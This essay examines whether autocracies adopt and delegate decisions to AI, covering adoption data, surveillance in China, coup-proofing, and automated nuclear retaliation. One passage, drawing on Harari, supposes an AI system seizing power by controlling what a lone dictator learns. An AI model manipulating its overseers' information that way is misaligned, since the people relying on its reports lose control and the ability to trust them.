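| 2020 | 90% | 89% | 1 |

The gap in internet adoption between democracies and autocracies nearly vanishes by 2020, even though autocracies are five years late throughout. Autocrats would therefore appear to block the internet in data from 2006 alone, but not in data from 2020 alone. A five-year delay gives little support to sceptics, whose argument depends on rulers holding out for decades.

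A fixed delay can't explain why monarchies overtook democracies. Oil money probably explains part of it, since several of the remaining ruling monarchs govern rich Gulf states. They also reduced the political risk by filtering the internet. According to Milner, in the late 1990s Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Yemen sent web traffic through a few monitored access points that blocked forbidden pages. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, filtering lowers γ, the damage that adoption does to a ruler's hold on power, so a ruler who can filter the internet has much less reason to keep it out. Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas, whom Milner cites, had already concluded from a study of eight authoritarian countries that the state could shape the internet to serve its own goals.

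Stier compares countries within a single year, so the method can't separate the effect of regime type from the effects of other differences between countries such as Norway and Kuwait. With fewer than 200 countries to compare, a small remaining difference between regimes could also be too uncertain to detect.

### A hundred technologies

The internet is an unusually political technology, so evidence about it might exaggerate how much autocrats resist new technologies in general. *Do political regimes matter for technology diffusion?* (Okada and Samreth, 2020) covers 104 technologies in 137 countries between 1901 and 2000. Democracies used health and agricultural technologies more widely, but the political regime made no difference for infrastructure, general technologies or those specific to other sectors.

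One plausible reason is that health and farming technologies benefit millions of ordinary people, whose votes an elected leader needs. An autocrat doesn't need those votes, but he needs roads and electricity as much as an elected leader does. If AI follows this pattern, democracies might adopt it faster in hospitals but not in tax offices. Okada and Samreth report only an association, though, and they combine technologies as different as those of 1901 and 2000 in a few broad groups. Their data also end just as the internet was taking off, so their result doesn't contradict Milner's.

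The same data can give completely different answers depending on the comparison. *Trade Liberalization, Democratization and Technology Adoption* (Cervellati, Naghavi and Toubal, 2013) uses a database, assembled by the economists Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, that records how much of each technology a country has, such as computers per person or tonnes of steel from electric furnaces. The sample covers 83 technologies in 129 countries from 1980 to 2000. Of these countries, 46 were democracies throughout, 26 autocracies throughout, and 57 changed.

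In comparisons between countries, democracies had about 4.4 times as much of a given technology as autocracies, or about 2.7 times as much after controlling for openness to trade. In comparisons of the same country before and after democratization, the average effect was negative. Most of the democratic lead therefore seems to come from lasting differences between countries, such as wealth. Milner describes earlier research in which the political scientist Pippa Norris likewise found that democracy's link with internet use faded after controlling for social and economic conditions.

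Cervellati and colleagues found significant gains only in countries that both democratized and opened to trade. Later estimates from the same database put the gain from both changes at 7% to 15%, far less than the fourfold difference between democracies and autocracies. Democratization made no clear difference in a closed economy, and opening to trade could slow technological change in an autocracy.

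They explain this slowdown with a model in which a small elite owns the land or mines and lives on what is left after paying the workers. In a closed economy, better manufacturing technology frees workers from the factories. The elite gains because these workers compete for jobs on its land, which lowers wages there, and because manufactured goods get cheaper. In an economy open to trade, factories can sell abroad, so better technology draws workers in and pushes wages up. A landowner with 1,000 workers would lose $2,000 a day if new factories raised the daily wage from $10 to $12. Manufactured goods would not get cheaper for him, because world markets set their price. An autocrat who represents such landowners therefore has more reason to resist technology after his country opens to trade.

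This result is surprising under the competition argument, in which exposure to markets pushes rulers toward new technology. In the model, a ruler who doesn't face elections welcomes better machines if his country is closed to world markets and resists them if it is open. But the model assumes that new technology raises wages in an open economy. If AI mostly replaces workers, wages could fall instead, and the landowner would want it whether or not his country trades.

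The measure of openness is a crude yes-or-no one, in which a country counts as closed if it has, among other things, very high tariffs, a socialist economy or a state monopoly on its main exports. Some of the apparent effect of trade may therefore come from dismantling central planning. Reverse causation is less of a worry here than with the internet, because the number of tractors in a country is unlikely to affect its constitution.

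### Lobbies and inventors

People other than rulers can also slow a technology down, as Soviet ministers did with OGAS. The influence of such lobbies is hard to measure because researchers can't observe most lobbying, and proxies for it, such as the quality of the courts, also affect a country's income in other ways. Economists can get around this by comparing technologies as well as countries. Some institutions make it harder for politicians to protect an old industry. If lobbies matter, those institutions should do more to speed up technologies that powerful groups oppose than to speed up others.

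Software that handles government licensing meets resistance under any government. In a democracy, the clerks it threatens can vote and join unions, while in an autocracy the resistance that matters is more likely to come from ministers. Studies that classify countries only as democracies or autocracies will miss this difference, because the lobbies may be equally strong in both and differ only in who belongs to them.

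Researchers have also studied whether democracies invent more. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that open societies learn faster because people are free to criticise and correct mistakes. Economists add that durable democracies tend to protect property better, which gives inventors more reason to invest. Some global comparisons find that democratization drives both invention and its spread, but *Democracy's limited impact on innovation*, an analysis of developing countries over time, found a small effect there. These studies are of little help in predicting how soon a government would use AI, because a ruler can rent a system that somebody else invented.

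The studies suggest that rulers who face no elections adopt most technologies at roughly the same pace as elected governments in similarly rich countries, though they may be a year or a few years late with technologies that threaten them directly. The modest effect of democracy that Milner and Solstad found is consistent with this. These are averages, and individual autocracies can delay much longer, as Cuba's government did with the internet.

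### Who uses AI

The UAE, an autocracy, shares first place with Singapore in the newest figures on AI use. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) presents Microsoft's estimate of the share of working-age people who use AI in each country, based on usage data that the company's software sends back. In mid-2025 the rate was 59% in both countries, compared with a world average of 15%. Most of the other countries with high rates were in Europe and North America, while rates were low in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same ranking, with rates from over 50% in the UAE and Singapore to under 10% in many poorer economies, but it apparently uses the same data, so it doesn't independently confirm Microsoft's estimate.

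No rich democracy matched the UAE in AI adoption, although many have similar incomes. Singapore is an imperfect example of democracy, because it holds elections but the same party has governed since independence. The UAE and Singapore therefore suggest that a population can take up AI very quickly without real electoral competition. But both are small, wealthy trading centres with many foreign professionals, so they poorly represent autocracies in general.

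Income and the kinds of jobs people do seem to explain much of the ranking. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) tested what predicts national AI use on three sets of figures, including Microsoft's for the first quarter of 2026. The exposure of a country's jobs to AI predicted use on its own, but added almost nothing once the analysis included national income and the share of workers in white-collar jobs. Use also differs by type of work within the United States, where the *International AI Safety Report* gives reported use of 18% in the information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The models in *The Jagged Global Economy* don't include political regime, so they can't show whether the UAE uses more AI than a democracy with the same income and jobs would.

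Microsoft's figures come from its own products and services, so they are less reliable for countries where people mostly use phones or local software. This makes them a doubtful guide to China, the autocracy that matters most. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) shows a similar pattern among the countries it covers. It compares each country's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, with the use expected from its population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected and Canada 2.9 times, while India used it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2 times. India and Nigeria both hold contested national elections, so income seems to matter more than elections here too. These figures cover only Claude, which was not officially available in China.

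Both companies count what residents do, which is only indirect evidence of what a government decides. A shop assistant in Dubai who asks a chatbot for a recipe adds as much to the UAE's total as an official who lets an AI system settle visa applications. High use shows that the ruler lets his people have the technology, but not how far he has gone with his plan for AI agents in government, because use by residents would look the same if every ministry still worked on paper.

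### Use and delegation can move in opposite directions

Anthropic's data also include the closest thing to a national measure of delegation. Anthropic distinguishes automation, in which a user hands over a complete task, from augmentation, in which the user works through the task with Claude or uses it to learn. People in countries that used Claude less were more likely to hand over complete tasks, even after Anthropic adjusted for differences in the tasks people bring in each country.

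If that pattern held for governments, a ranking by use could be almost the reverse of a ranking by delegation. But it might not, since the figures cover individual users. Over half of use in India was also for writing code, compared with about a third worldwide. Someone who asks Claude for a finished program has delegated the writing, but still decides what the program is for and whether to run it. Users in low-use countries may also be mostly early enthusiasts, who could behave differently from the office workers who come later.

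Almost every other dataset in this field counts machines, users or output. None of them records whether officials who have computers still make their own decisions, so they neither support nor refute the sceptic's claim.

### What a measure of delegation would record

A measure of delegation would have to count each type of decision separately. Suppose a ministry renews 95,000 parking permits a year with no human review and sends 40 factory applications to the minister. An overall count would show more than 99% of decisions delegated, although the minister still makes all the ones that matter to him.

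For each type, the record would show whether the AI system's proposal takes effect if nobody objects by a deadline, how long an official spends on it, and how often officials change proposals. If two ministries each handled 100,000 applications and used AI on all of them, a survey of AI use would score both at 100%. But if officials changed 8% of the proposals in the first ministry and 0.2% in the second, the second would appear to have delegated far more.

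That conclusion could be wrong, because officials also change few proposals when the system is nearly always right. The ministries could find out by planting errors. Suppose each planted 200 bad proposals, and officials caught 170 in the first ministry and five in the second. Officials in the second could still overrule the system but would no longer know when they should, so their ministry would have lost what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over these decisions.

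A good measure would also record who sets the system's aims and whether the office could manage without it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) partly does this. It compares six AI systems in liberal democracies, autocracies and regimes in between on the same ten dimensions, starting with who defined each system's goal and who approved it. Such case studies show much more about control than a national percentage does, but six systems chosen for their link to authoritarian practices can't show how common delegation is. In principle, an office could easily test whether it can manage alone by switching the system off for a week and counting how many permits the remaining staff can issue.

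Most of this would require governments to cooperate, and the most closed ones are the least likely to do so. Ministries also have reasons to misreport. A ministry that wants to please a modernising ruler will exaggerate how much it has automated, and one that fears blame for an AI system's mistakes will insist that an official approved everything.

Outsiders can still measure how quickly decisions arrive. The manufacturer in the first section's example and hundreds of other applicants could record when they applied and when they got an answer. If complicated permits regularly came back within twenty minutes, including at three in the morning, officials were probably not reviewing them. Slow answers would be harder to interpret, because a file that took six weeks may have spent most of that time waiting for a minister to sign a decision the software had already made.

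## Why a ruler without rivals might still want to delegate to AI

Even a ruler who faces no elections, creditors or hostile neighbours could have a reason to give officials' jobs to AI. Officials can be slow, and he also has to trust them. An autocrat depends on thousands of police chiefs, generals, censors and tax collectors, any of whom may lie to him, steal from him or help someone else take his place. An AI system has no family ties to the army and, if it works as its designers intend, no ambition to rule.

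### Able officials and loyal ones

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin described the ruler's difficulty in a 2011 paper, *Dictators and Their Viziers*. A vizier was a Muslim ruler's chief minister, and here stands for any powerful subordinate. They explain it again in *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024), a survey of research on dictatorships.

A ruler can't watch everything himself, so he hires an agent to tell him which dangers are real. A competent agent is better at telling a real threat, such as a new opposition leader or a change in the public mood, from a false alarm. He is also better at seeing when the ruler is about to fall, which is when changing sides benefits the agent most. A less able agent can't tell a doomed ruler from a safe one, so he rarely picks the right moment to betray him. An insecure or cautious ruler therefore chooses the less able agent, even though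 in the model he could hire anyone, and ends up knowing little about his own country.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes it as the first model of the trade-off. He and two colleagues are working on a version in which the agent can try to take power in a coup.

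The evidence that Egorov and Sonin collect comes mainly from China. One study found that Mao purged the most competent members of the elite during the Cultural Revolution (1966–76) and that mediocre people replaced them. Another, of 12,000 Chinese army appointments, found that when the regime's concern shifted from foreign to domestic enemies, it promoted more officers who were politically loyal and fewer who had combat experience. According to a third study, the Party avoided this trade-off between loyalty and competence after Mao by rotating officials between jobs and promoting them through its own ranks, although a fourth found that connections still mattered greatly at the very top. A ruler with an organised party therefore has a way out of the trade-off that doesn't need software, while a ruler who governs through relatives and friends lacks one.

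His problem also tends to get worse with time. In Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, repression makes a ruler safer for the moment but means he would lose more if he fell. He therefore cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and makes more bad decisions. If this is right, the rulers who have been repressing people longest have the strongest reason to replace their officials.

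### An army strong enough to protect him

Soldiers pose the same problem in a more severe form, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to defend the ruler is also strong enough to depose him, so weakening it to prevent a coup may leave it unable to defend him.

Rulers have tried dividing the army into rival forces (coup-proofing) and paying it well. Egorov and Sonin cite research showing that coups are more common in countries that spend a smaller share of their income on the military, so paying well seems to help. A serious foreign war may also ease the dilemma, since a general who seized power would inherit the war.

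AI offers a ruler weapons that need fewer soldiers. The advanced arms that Hariri and Wingender studied did not protect rulers from military coups, but drones that find their own targets might. Such drones could also make a coup easier, because a conspiracy that once needed 500 officers might need only the five technicians who control the drones.

### Comparing the three candidates

Suppose a ruler must decide who will watch for plots against him. In any year there is a one-in-five chance that a serious plot forms, and he falls if nobody warns him. He has three candidates, and all their numbers are invented:

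- An able police chief spots 90% of plots but joins the plotters in 30% of the cases he spots.
- A loyal cousin never betrays him but spots only 70%.
- An AI system spots 85%, but in 10% of those cases someone with access to it, such as an engineer or the supplier, hides the warning.

| Who watches | Plots the ruler hears about | Chance of falling each year | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
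| Able police chief | 63% | 7.4% | 46% |
| Loyal cousin | 70% | 6.0% | 54% |
| AI system | 76.5% | 4.7% | 62% |

The ruler does better with the cousin than with the police chief, as in Egorov and Sonin's model, and better still with the AI system. But the AI system loses its advantage over the cousin if people hide more than about 18% of its warnings, or if poor data cause it to detect fewer than about 78% of plots.

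Here the system only raises the alarm, and the ruler decides whom to arrest. He keeps the formal decision in all three cases, but he can't act on a plot he never hears about. If he replaces his police chief with software, he depends on the software instead.

### Cameras and protests in China

The best evidence that AI helps autocrats control their populations comes from Chinese police forces. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of about 9,300 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. They identified those that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of facial-recognition software, and compared 344 prefectures, the administrative areas below the provinces.

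Local unrest led to purchases of facial-recognition AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts for 18 more incidents, in a country where the average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. An economic boom or slump might have caused both the unrest and the spending, but the estimated effect grew to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations when it was based on changes in unrest caused by the weather, such as thunderstorms that keep people indoors.

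Showing that the purchases worked was harder, because places with more unrest buy more AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested how much weather that favours protest still raised unrest once the police had the software. Such weather raised unrest everywhere, but by about a quarter less in prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI, and by at least half less where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by banks, schools and hospitals didn't either, which suggests that the effect came from policing rather than from a generally modern local government.

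The figure of a quarter is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about a half in the simplest version of the test. The weather is random, but local governments chose how much AI to buy, so some unmeasured difference between them could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues checked several possible explanations, including earlier unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders, and none of them explained it. They also say they don't think AI is the main source of China's stability.

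The study also found that a year after a police force bought the software, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. The state had fewer patrolmen to pay and trust, but human officers still read the software's output. The study records purchases, so it can't show whether those officers judged each match or simply sent a car.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, are more doubtful. They point to the China Dissent Monitor, whose count of protests kept rising as surveillance spread. People kept protesting about unpaid wages, seized land and pollution, and in 2022 a movement against Covid lockdowns ended in open criticism of the national leadership. They add that constant surveillance may reduce trust in the government, and that people who trust it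 less protest more.

The two accounts can both be true, because police software could prevent some protests while other causes increase the total. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. The periods also differ, since the Monitor began counting in 2022 and the data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020. A ruler has reason to buy a tool that prevents some protests even if it can't prevent them all.

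### False alarms and missed threats

A system that predicts who will cause trouble flags anyone who scores above a set threshold. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that any threshold puts the ruler at risk, because a low one flags so many innocent people that it creates new opponents, and a high one misses real threats. The article uses the term "threshold whiplash" for the Chinese government's cycle of tightening and then abruptly loosening its controls.

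In a hypothetical city of ten million people, 1,000 are organising against the regime. At a low threshold, a detection system catches 900 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else, about 100,000 people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is an organiser. At a high threshold, it wrongly flags only about 1,000 people but misses 600 organisers. Better software would make fewer errors at both thresholds, but someone would still have to choose between them.

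The low threshold also gives the system more control over who is arrested. Police with 100,000 names to review will approve most of what the system proposes because of the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe, even if the ruler requires a person to approve every arrest.

### Learning from frightened people

AI could also make a ruler's information worse. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that it distorts decisions in autocracies and makes dictators more dangerous. An AI system in an autocracy learns from data that frightened people produce. Citizens hide their opinions, officials report what their superiors want to hear, and censors delete the candid views that people do express.

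In a hypothetical country, people in an angry province post 1,000 complaints a month and people in a calm one post 200. Censors delete 90% of the complaints from the angry province and none from the calm one. A system trained on the remaining posts would have 100 complaints from the angry province and 200 from the calm one, so it would rank the angry province as calmer. A larger model trained on the same posts would make the same mistake more confidently.

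Bias exists in democracies too, but it is easier to see there. If a hiring algorithm discriminates against an ethnic group, its members can protest with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the people at the top may never find out. Farrell called this argument "no more than a plausible conjecture" in an earlier essay, *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, and nobody seems to have tested it directly since. *AI-tocracy* doesn't settle it, because fewer protests don't show that the ruler understands why people are angry.

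There are two good replies. First, censors have to see a post before they remove it, so the ruler can keep the deleted posts for his own system, although he still won't have the posts that people were too frightened to write. Records of payments, travel and electricity use are also harder to fake than reports. Second, the AI only has to be better than the frightened officials it replaces. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported grain harvests far above the real ones, and Egorov and Sonin suggest that putting loyalty above competence helped cause the famine that killed millions. Satellite estimates of the harvest could have been wrong by 20% and still been a great improvement.

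How much accurate information a ruler needs also depends on where his money comes from. Egorov and Sonin describe their earlier work with Sergei Guriev, which found that dictatorships with more oil have less press freedom. A ruler without oil needs a fairly free press to learn which of his officials are failing, although his citizens then read the same news. A ruler with oil can manage without this information. AI surveillance could tempt the ruler without oil most, because it could give him information that the public doesn't share. But whoever runs the surveillance still has power over him, much as a secret police chief does.

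### Winning over one man

Farrell (2023) writes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that he worked on the essay with Newman and Wallace because he was vexed by a 2018 article in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI would suit authoritarian rule. In his later book *Nexus* (2024), Harari argues that AI poses a particular danger to dictators. He reasons that an AI system trying to take power in a democracy would have to get past a legislature, courts, local governments and the press, while in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one suspicious man. He compares this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled what reached him.

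Sejanus could hold power without the emperor's title because the emperor learned about Rome through him. An AI system that summarised every report for a modern ruler would be in the same position. The system itself could exploit that position, but so could an engineer, a foreign supplier or an ambitious relative.

A ruler who relies on one AI system for everything risks losing all his sources of information at once. Suppose he has five security chiefs, and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that all five are corrupt is about three in ten million, so he will almost certainly hear the truth from someone. If one AI system replaces all five and has the same 5% chance of being captured, there is a 5% chance that he hears the truth from no one. He could buy five systems from five suppliers, as the Kims have several security agencies, but systems trained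 on similar data may fail together.

Harari's argument assumes that the ruler trusts the AI's reports. Dictators who have survived for decades are usually distrustful, and Tiberius eventually had Sejanus executed after a warning reached him by another route. The danger is therefore greatest for an ageing ruler who has already dismissed his other informants.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's rulers have less to fear from their officials than most autocrats do. Nobody has overthrown the federal government since the country was founded in 1971. The rulers have oil, foreign allies and plenty of money to pay civil servants, yet they have announced some of the world's most ambitious plans for AI in government.

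In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the UAE planned to use AI to help write and revise laws. The cabinet had approved a new office for this. Its system would link federal and local laws to court rulings and public services, track each law's effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70%. Two months later Sheikh Mohammed announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The plan for AI agents to deliver half of government services followed in April 2026.

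| Plan | How far it has visibly gone | Who has the formal decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI in drafting laws (2025) | An office exists, but the government has published little about which laws the system has shaped | The cabinet and the rulers of the seven emirates |
| AI adviser in the cabinet (2025) | Due to start in January 2026, with little public detail about its advice | The ministers, since the system only advises |
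| AI agents for half of services (2026) | In August 2026 officials met to launch the strategy and policy part | Officials, by the line "Human leads", though probably not case by case |

None of these plans takes a formal power away from a ruler. The cabinet prepares federal laws, a partly elected council gives its opinion, and the president issues them with the approval of the emirates' rulers. Some real authority could still shift to an AI system that constantly proposes amendments, because it would help decide which laws the cabinet discusses. The rulers may not mind, because they probably care about a few dozen laws, not rules on parking or food labels.

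The UAE's plans are only weak evidence that distrust of officials leads rulers to delegate. Sheikh Mohammed has talked about speed and efficiency, and the plans also advertise the country to investors. The state may also want to automate its offices so that it needs fewer foreign employees, since citizens make up only about a tenth of the population. A dictator whose generals were plotting against him would have stronger reasons to replace his subordinates with AI, but fewer engineers he could trust to do it.

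### What a ruler would hand over first

A ruler insulated from voters and markets faces less outside pressure to delegate to AI, but he still wants subordinates who don't steal, leak or plot. This should matter much more for some jobs than for others.

Censorship is probably the clearest case. If people write 100 million posts a day and a censor can read 5,000, the state needs 20,000 censors to read them all, and they spend their days reading what the ruler doesn't want anyone to know. Software that deletes posts removes most of those readers, and a wrongly deleted joke doesn't hurt the ruler. Police work comes next, because automating it leaves fewer armed men who might refuse an order, but a wrongful arrest can start the kind of protest the ruler fears. Clerks can't overthrow him, but they take bribes. Software could issue licences instead, and he can check it by submitting false applications.

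A ruler has no subordinate to replace in the decisions he makes himself, so he gains nothing that way by handing them to AI. If he asked an AI system to choose his generals or divide his budget, he would be giving power to an adviser more capable than any he has dismissed. Egorov and Sonin note that ageing leaders in Egypt, Libya, Zimbabwe and elsewhere failed for years to hand any power to a chosen successor, partly because a successor may gain power over the old ruler's fate. Rulers who won't share power with their own successors are unlikely to give it to a supplier's software.

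Rulers are more likely to lose some control unintentionally, through work they were glad to hand over. A ruler may insist on deciding every arrest of an important person himself, but if software has replaced the officers who used to bring him names, he will choose only from the names it sends him.

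## Military command, nuclear weapons and the speed of decision

In war, a ruler faces deadlines that he does not face in peacetime, because a missile can land before his officers have decided how to respond. If competition can force any ruler to let machines decide, it should do so first in his armed forces.

### Ninety seconds

Imagine a warship whose radar detects a low-flying missile 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 90 seconds. The ship needs 20 of those seconds to track it and get an interceptor to it, which leaves 70 for the decision. If the officers need 40 seconds to identify the object, check that it isn't a friendly aircraft and give the order, they have half a minute to spare. (All these numbers are invented.)

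If the enemy buys a missile three times as fast, it arrives in 30 seconds and leaves the officers ten seconds for a decision that takes 40. They would also fail against eight of the slower missiles arriving at once, because eight 40-second decisions take more than five minutes. The captain's remaining option is a mode in which the system fires by itself unless a sailor stops it. He still decides when to switch that mode on and in which directions the system may fire, but he decides once, in advance, for every missile.

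American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, James Johnson writes that Army investigators found automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's judgement instead of checking it, to be one factor. He adds that people tend to make less effort when they share a monitoring task with a machine, much as they do when they share a task with colleagues. A person in the firing sequence may therefore take up valuable seconds without adding much judgement.

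Faster decisions by one side also give the other less time to think. Speakers at a UN forum in late 2026 warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

### Decisions that can wait

Most military decisions have no countdown.

| Decision | Time usually available | Cost of an extra hour of human review |
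|---|---|---|
| Whether to shoot at an incoming missile | Seconds to minutes | Possibly the ship |
| Whether to strike a moving vehicle | Minutes to hours | Often the target |
| Whether to strike a building | Days | Little, unless there are thousands of buildings |
| How to conduct a campaign | Weeks to months | Very little |
| Whether to start a war | Months | Almost nothing |

Speed matters in a campaign. In May 1940 French commanders sent orders so slowly that German divisions had often moved before the orders arrived, and France fell in six weeks. But the Germans were faster because they had radios and let officers use their own judgement, without any machine making decisions for them.

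Leaders face the least pressure to delegate to AI for speed when they are deciding whether to start a war. Russia began massing troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and invaded the following February. A faster decision would have gained Vladimir Putin nothing, and he misjudged Ukraine's resistance because he had bad information, not because he lacked time.

Automation at lower levels could still leave leaders with little say over whether a war starts. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, warn that relying too much on AI risks unintended engagements and leaves less room for diplomacy. If two fleets of autonomous drones started shooting at each other, both leaders would keep the right to declare war, but in practice they would be deciding whether to stop fighting that had already begun.

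### Armies built not to rebel

Many autocrats make their armies slow on purpose. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), a comparison of authoritarian armies, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers and keep them apart, as Kim Jong-il did, and that they also restrict training and make commanders ask the centre before they act. Rulers who fear foreign enemies more do the opposite. North and South Vietnam both had authoritarian governments, but the North's leaders had little to fear from their generals, and their army fought much better.

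Saddam Hussein began delegating more to his commanders partway through Iraq's war with Iran (1980–88). At first, they could do little without approval from Baghdad. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, more than five years into the war, he trusted professional officers enough to let them plan and train properly, especially in the elite Republican Guard. In April 1988 they retook Faw in less than two days.

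Central control can delay a strike until the target has gone. Suppose an observer spots a rocket launcher that will drive away in 15 minutes. In a coup-proofed army, his report goes to the brigade, the division and the capital in turn. Each takes ten minutes, so approval comes 15 minutes too late. An army that lets its captains approve strikes fires after five minutes.

Fear of coups could slow the adoption of AI. Software that links many units has to share information among them, which coup-proofing prevents, and generals who can see the whole battlefield on one screen are better placed to coordinate against the ruler. A system like the US Navy's Project Overmatch, which Mishra and colleagues describe as an effort to connect every sensor to every shooter, would worry a dictator who fears a coup.

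One could also conclude that coup-proofing strengthens the pressure to delegate to AI. If software can approve the strike on the launcher in five minutes, it saves the coup-proofed army 25 minutes and saves no time for an army that trusts its captains. The dictator's army would then be as fast as the other, and he would have to trust only the people who run the software.

I think each conclusion is right about a different kind of system. A ruler who fears his officers should welcome AI that replaces crews and reports to him, and resist AI that connects his generals to one another. Kim Jong Un's demand for highly autonomous drones fits this explanation, but it also fits many others. Talmadge's cases all predate modern military AI, and armies whose rulers fear coups publish very little about their networks.

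### Retaliation after the leader's death

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if the attacker expects nuclear retaliation. A surprise strike that kills the leadership (a decapitating strike) might leave nobody able to give the order. A ruler can guard against this by hiding weapons where a strike can't reach them, usually in submarines. He can give officers standing permission to launch if they lose contact with him, as President Eisenhower did for some American commanders in the late 1950s. Or he can build a system that retaliates without further orders.

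Submarines are expensive, and giving officers standing permission to launch requires trusting them. Johnson therefore argues that an authoritarian regime that fears a coup or foreign interference may automate its nuclear forces to involve only a small circle of trusted officials. His examples are China, North Korea and Pakistan. He expects democracies to be more reluctant because of their accountability, launch procedures and stable civil-military relations.

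A hypothetical example shows why a vulnerable arsenal makes automation more attractive. Suppose a dictator with a few missiles and one bunker has a 30% chance of being able to retaliate after a surprise attack, and automation would raise it to 90%. A state with submarines already has a 95% chance, which automation would raise to 97%. In both countries, automation brings a 0.1% chance each year of a launch by mistake, or about 3% over 30 years. The dictator might accept that risk for a gain of 60 percentage points, but the other state would be foolish to accept it for a gain of two.

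This kind of delegation should appeal even to a ruler who refuses every other kind, because he gives up only a decision that he expects will need to be made after his death. The danger is that the system acts while he is still alive.

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a system with Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. In a crisis, the leadership had to switch it on. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether it still had contact with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch special rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the nuclear missiles.

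People therefore made decisions at both ends of the process. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. It is unclear how much the officers would really have decided, since they would have been underground with no information except what the system gave them. Perimeter did give the leaders time to see whether a warning was real, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died.

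Soviet leaders had reason to doubt warnings. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Perimeter would not have fired on that alarm, because it required actual explosions. Johnson describes another Soviet system, VRYAN, a computer program meant to warn of a surprise American attack. It ran on biased data and so reinforced the Kremlin's belief that Washington was preparing to strike first. Farrell's worry about machines that learn from frightened officials applies most to nuclear warning.

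North Korea's law of September 2022 goes further on paper. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, it requires a strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. Either a computer or officers with sealed orders could carry this out, and outsiders don't know which arrangement exists, if either does. Publishing the law may by itself deter a strike on the North's leaders, whom South Korea has openly planned to target in a war. The Soviet leaders lost that benefit by keeping Perimeter secret.

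Both cases fit Johnson's argument, but neither shows a ruler giving a machine the final decision. China so far counts against his argument. According to Johnson, it kept its warheads apart from its missiles, and the evidence did not suggest that Beijing had authorised anyone to launch if a first strike killed the leadership. China has enlarged its arsenal considerably since he wrote.

### Promises to keep people in control

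The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar promises that year. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement covers less than the American promise. It protects human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mention software that identifies an attack, estimates its size or drafts a list of replies. A president with eight minutes to choose among three options on a screen would meet the statement's standard of human control, even if AI had selected the options. Neither leader offered a way to check compliance, and neither gave up anything he was known to want.

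UN votes show more about which states resist limits. The counts below come from three UN press releases: *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* (2024) and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The First Committee is the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

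| Subject and body | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, General Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, General Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

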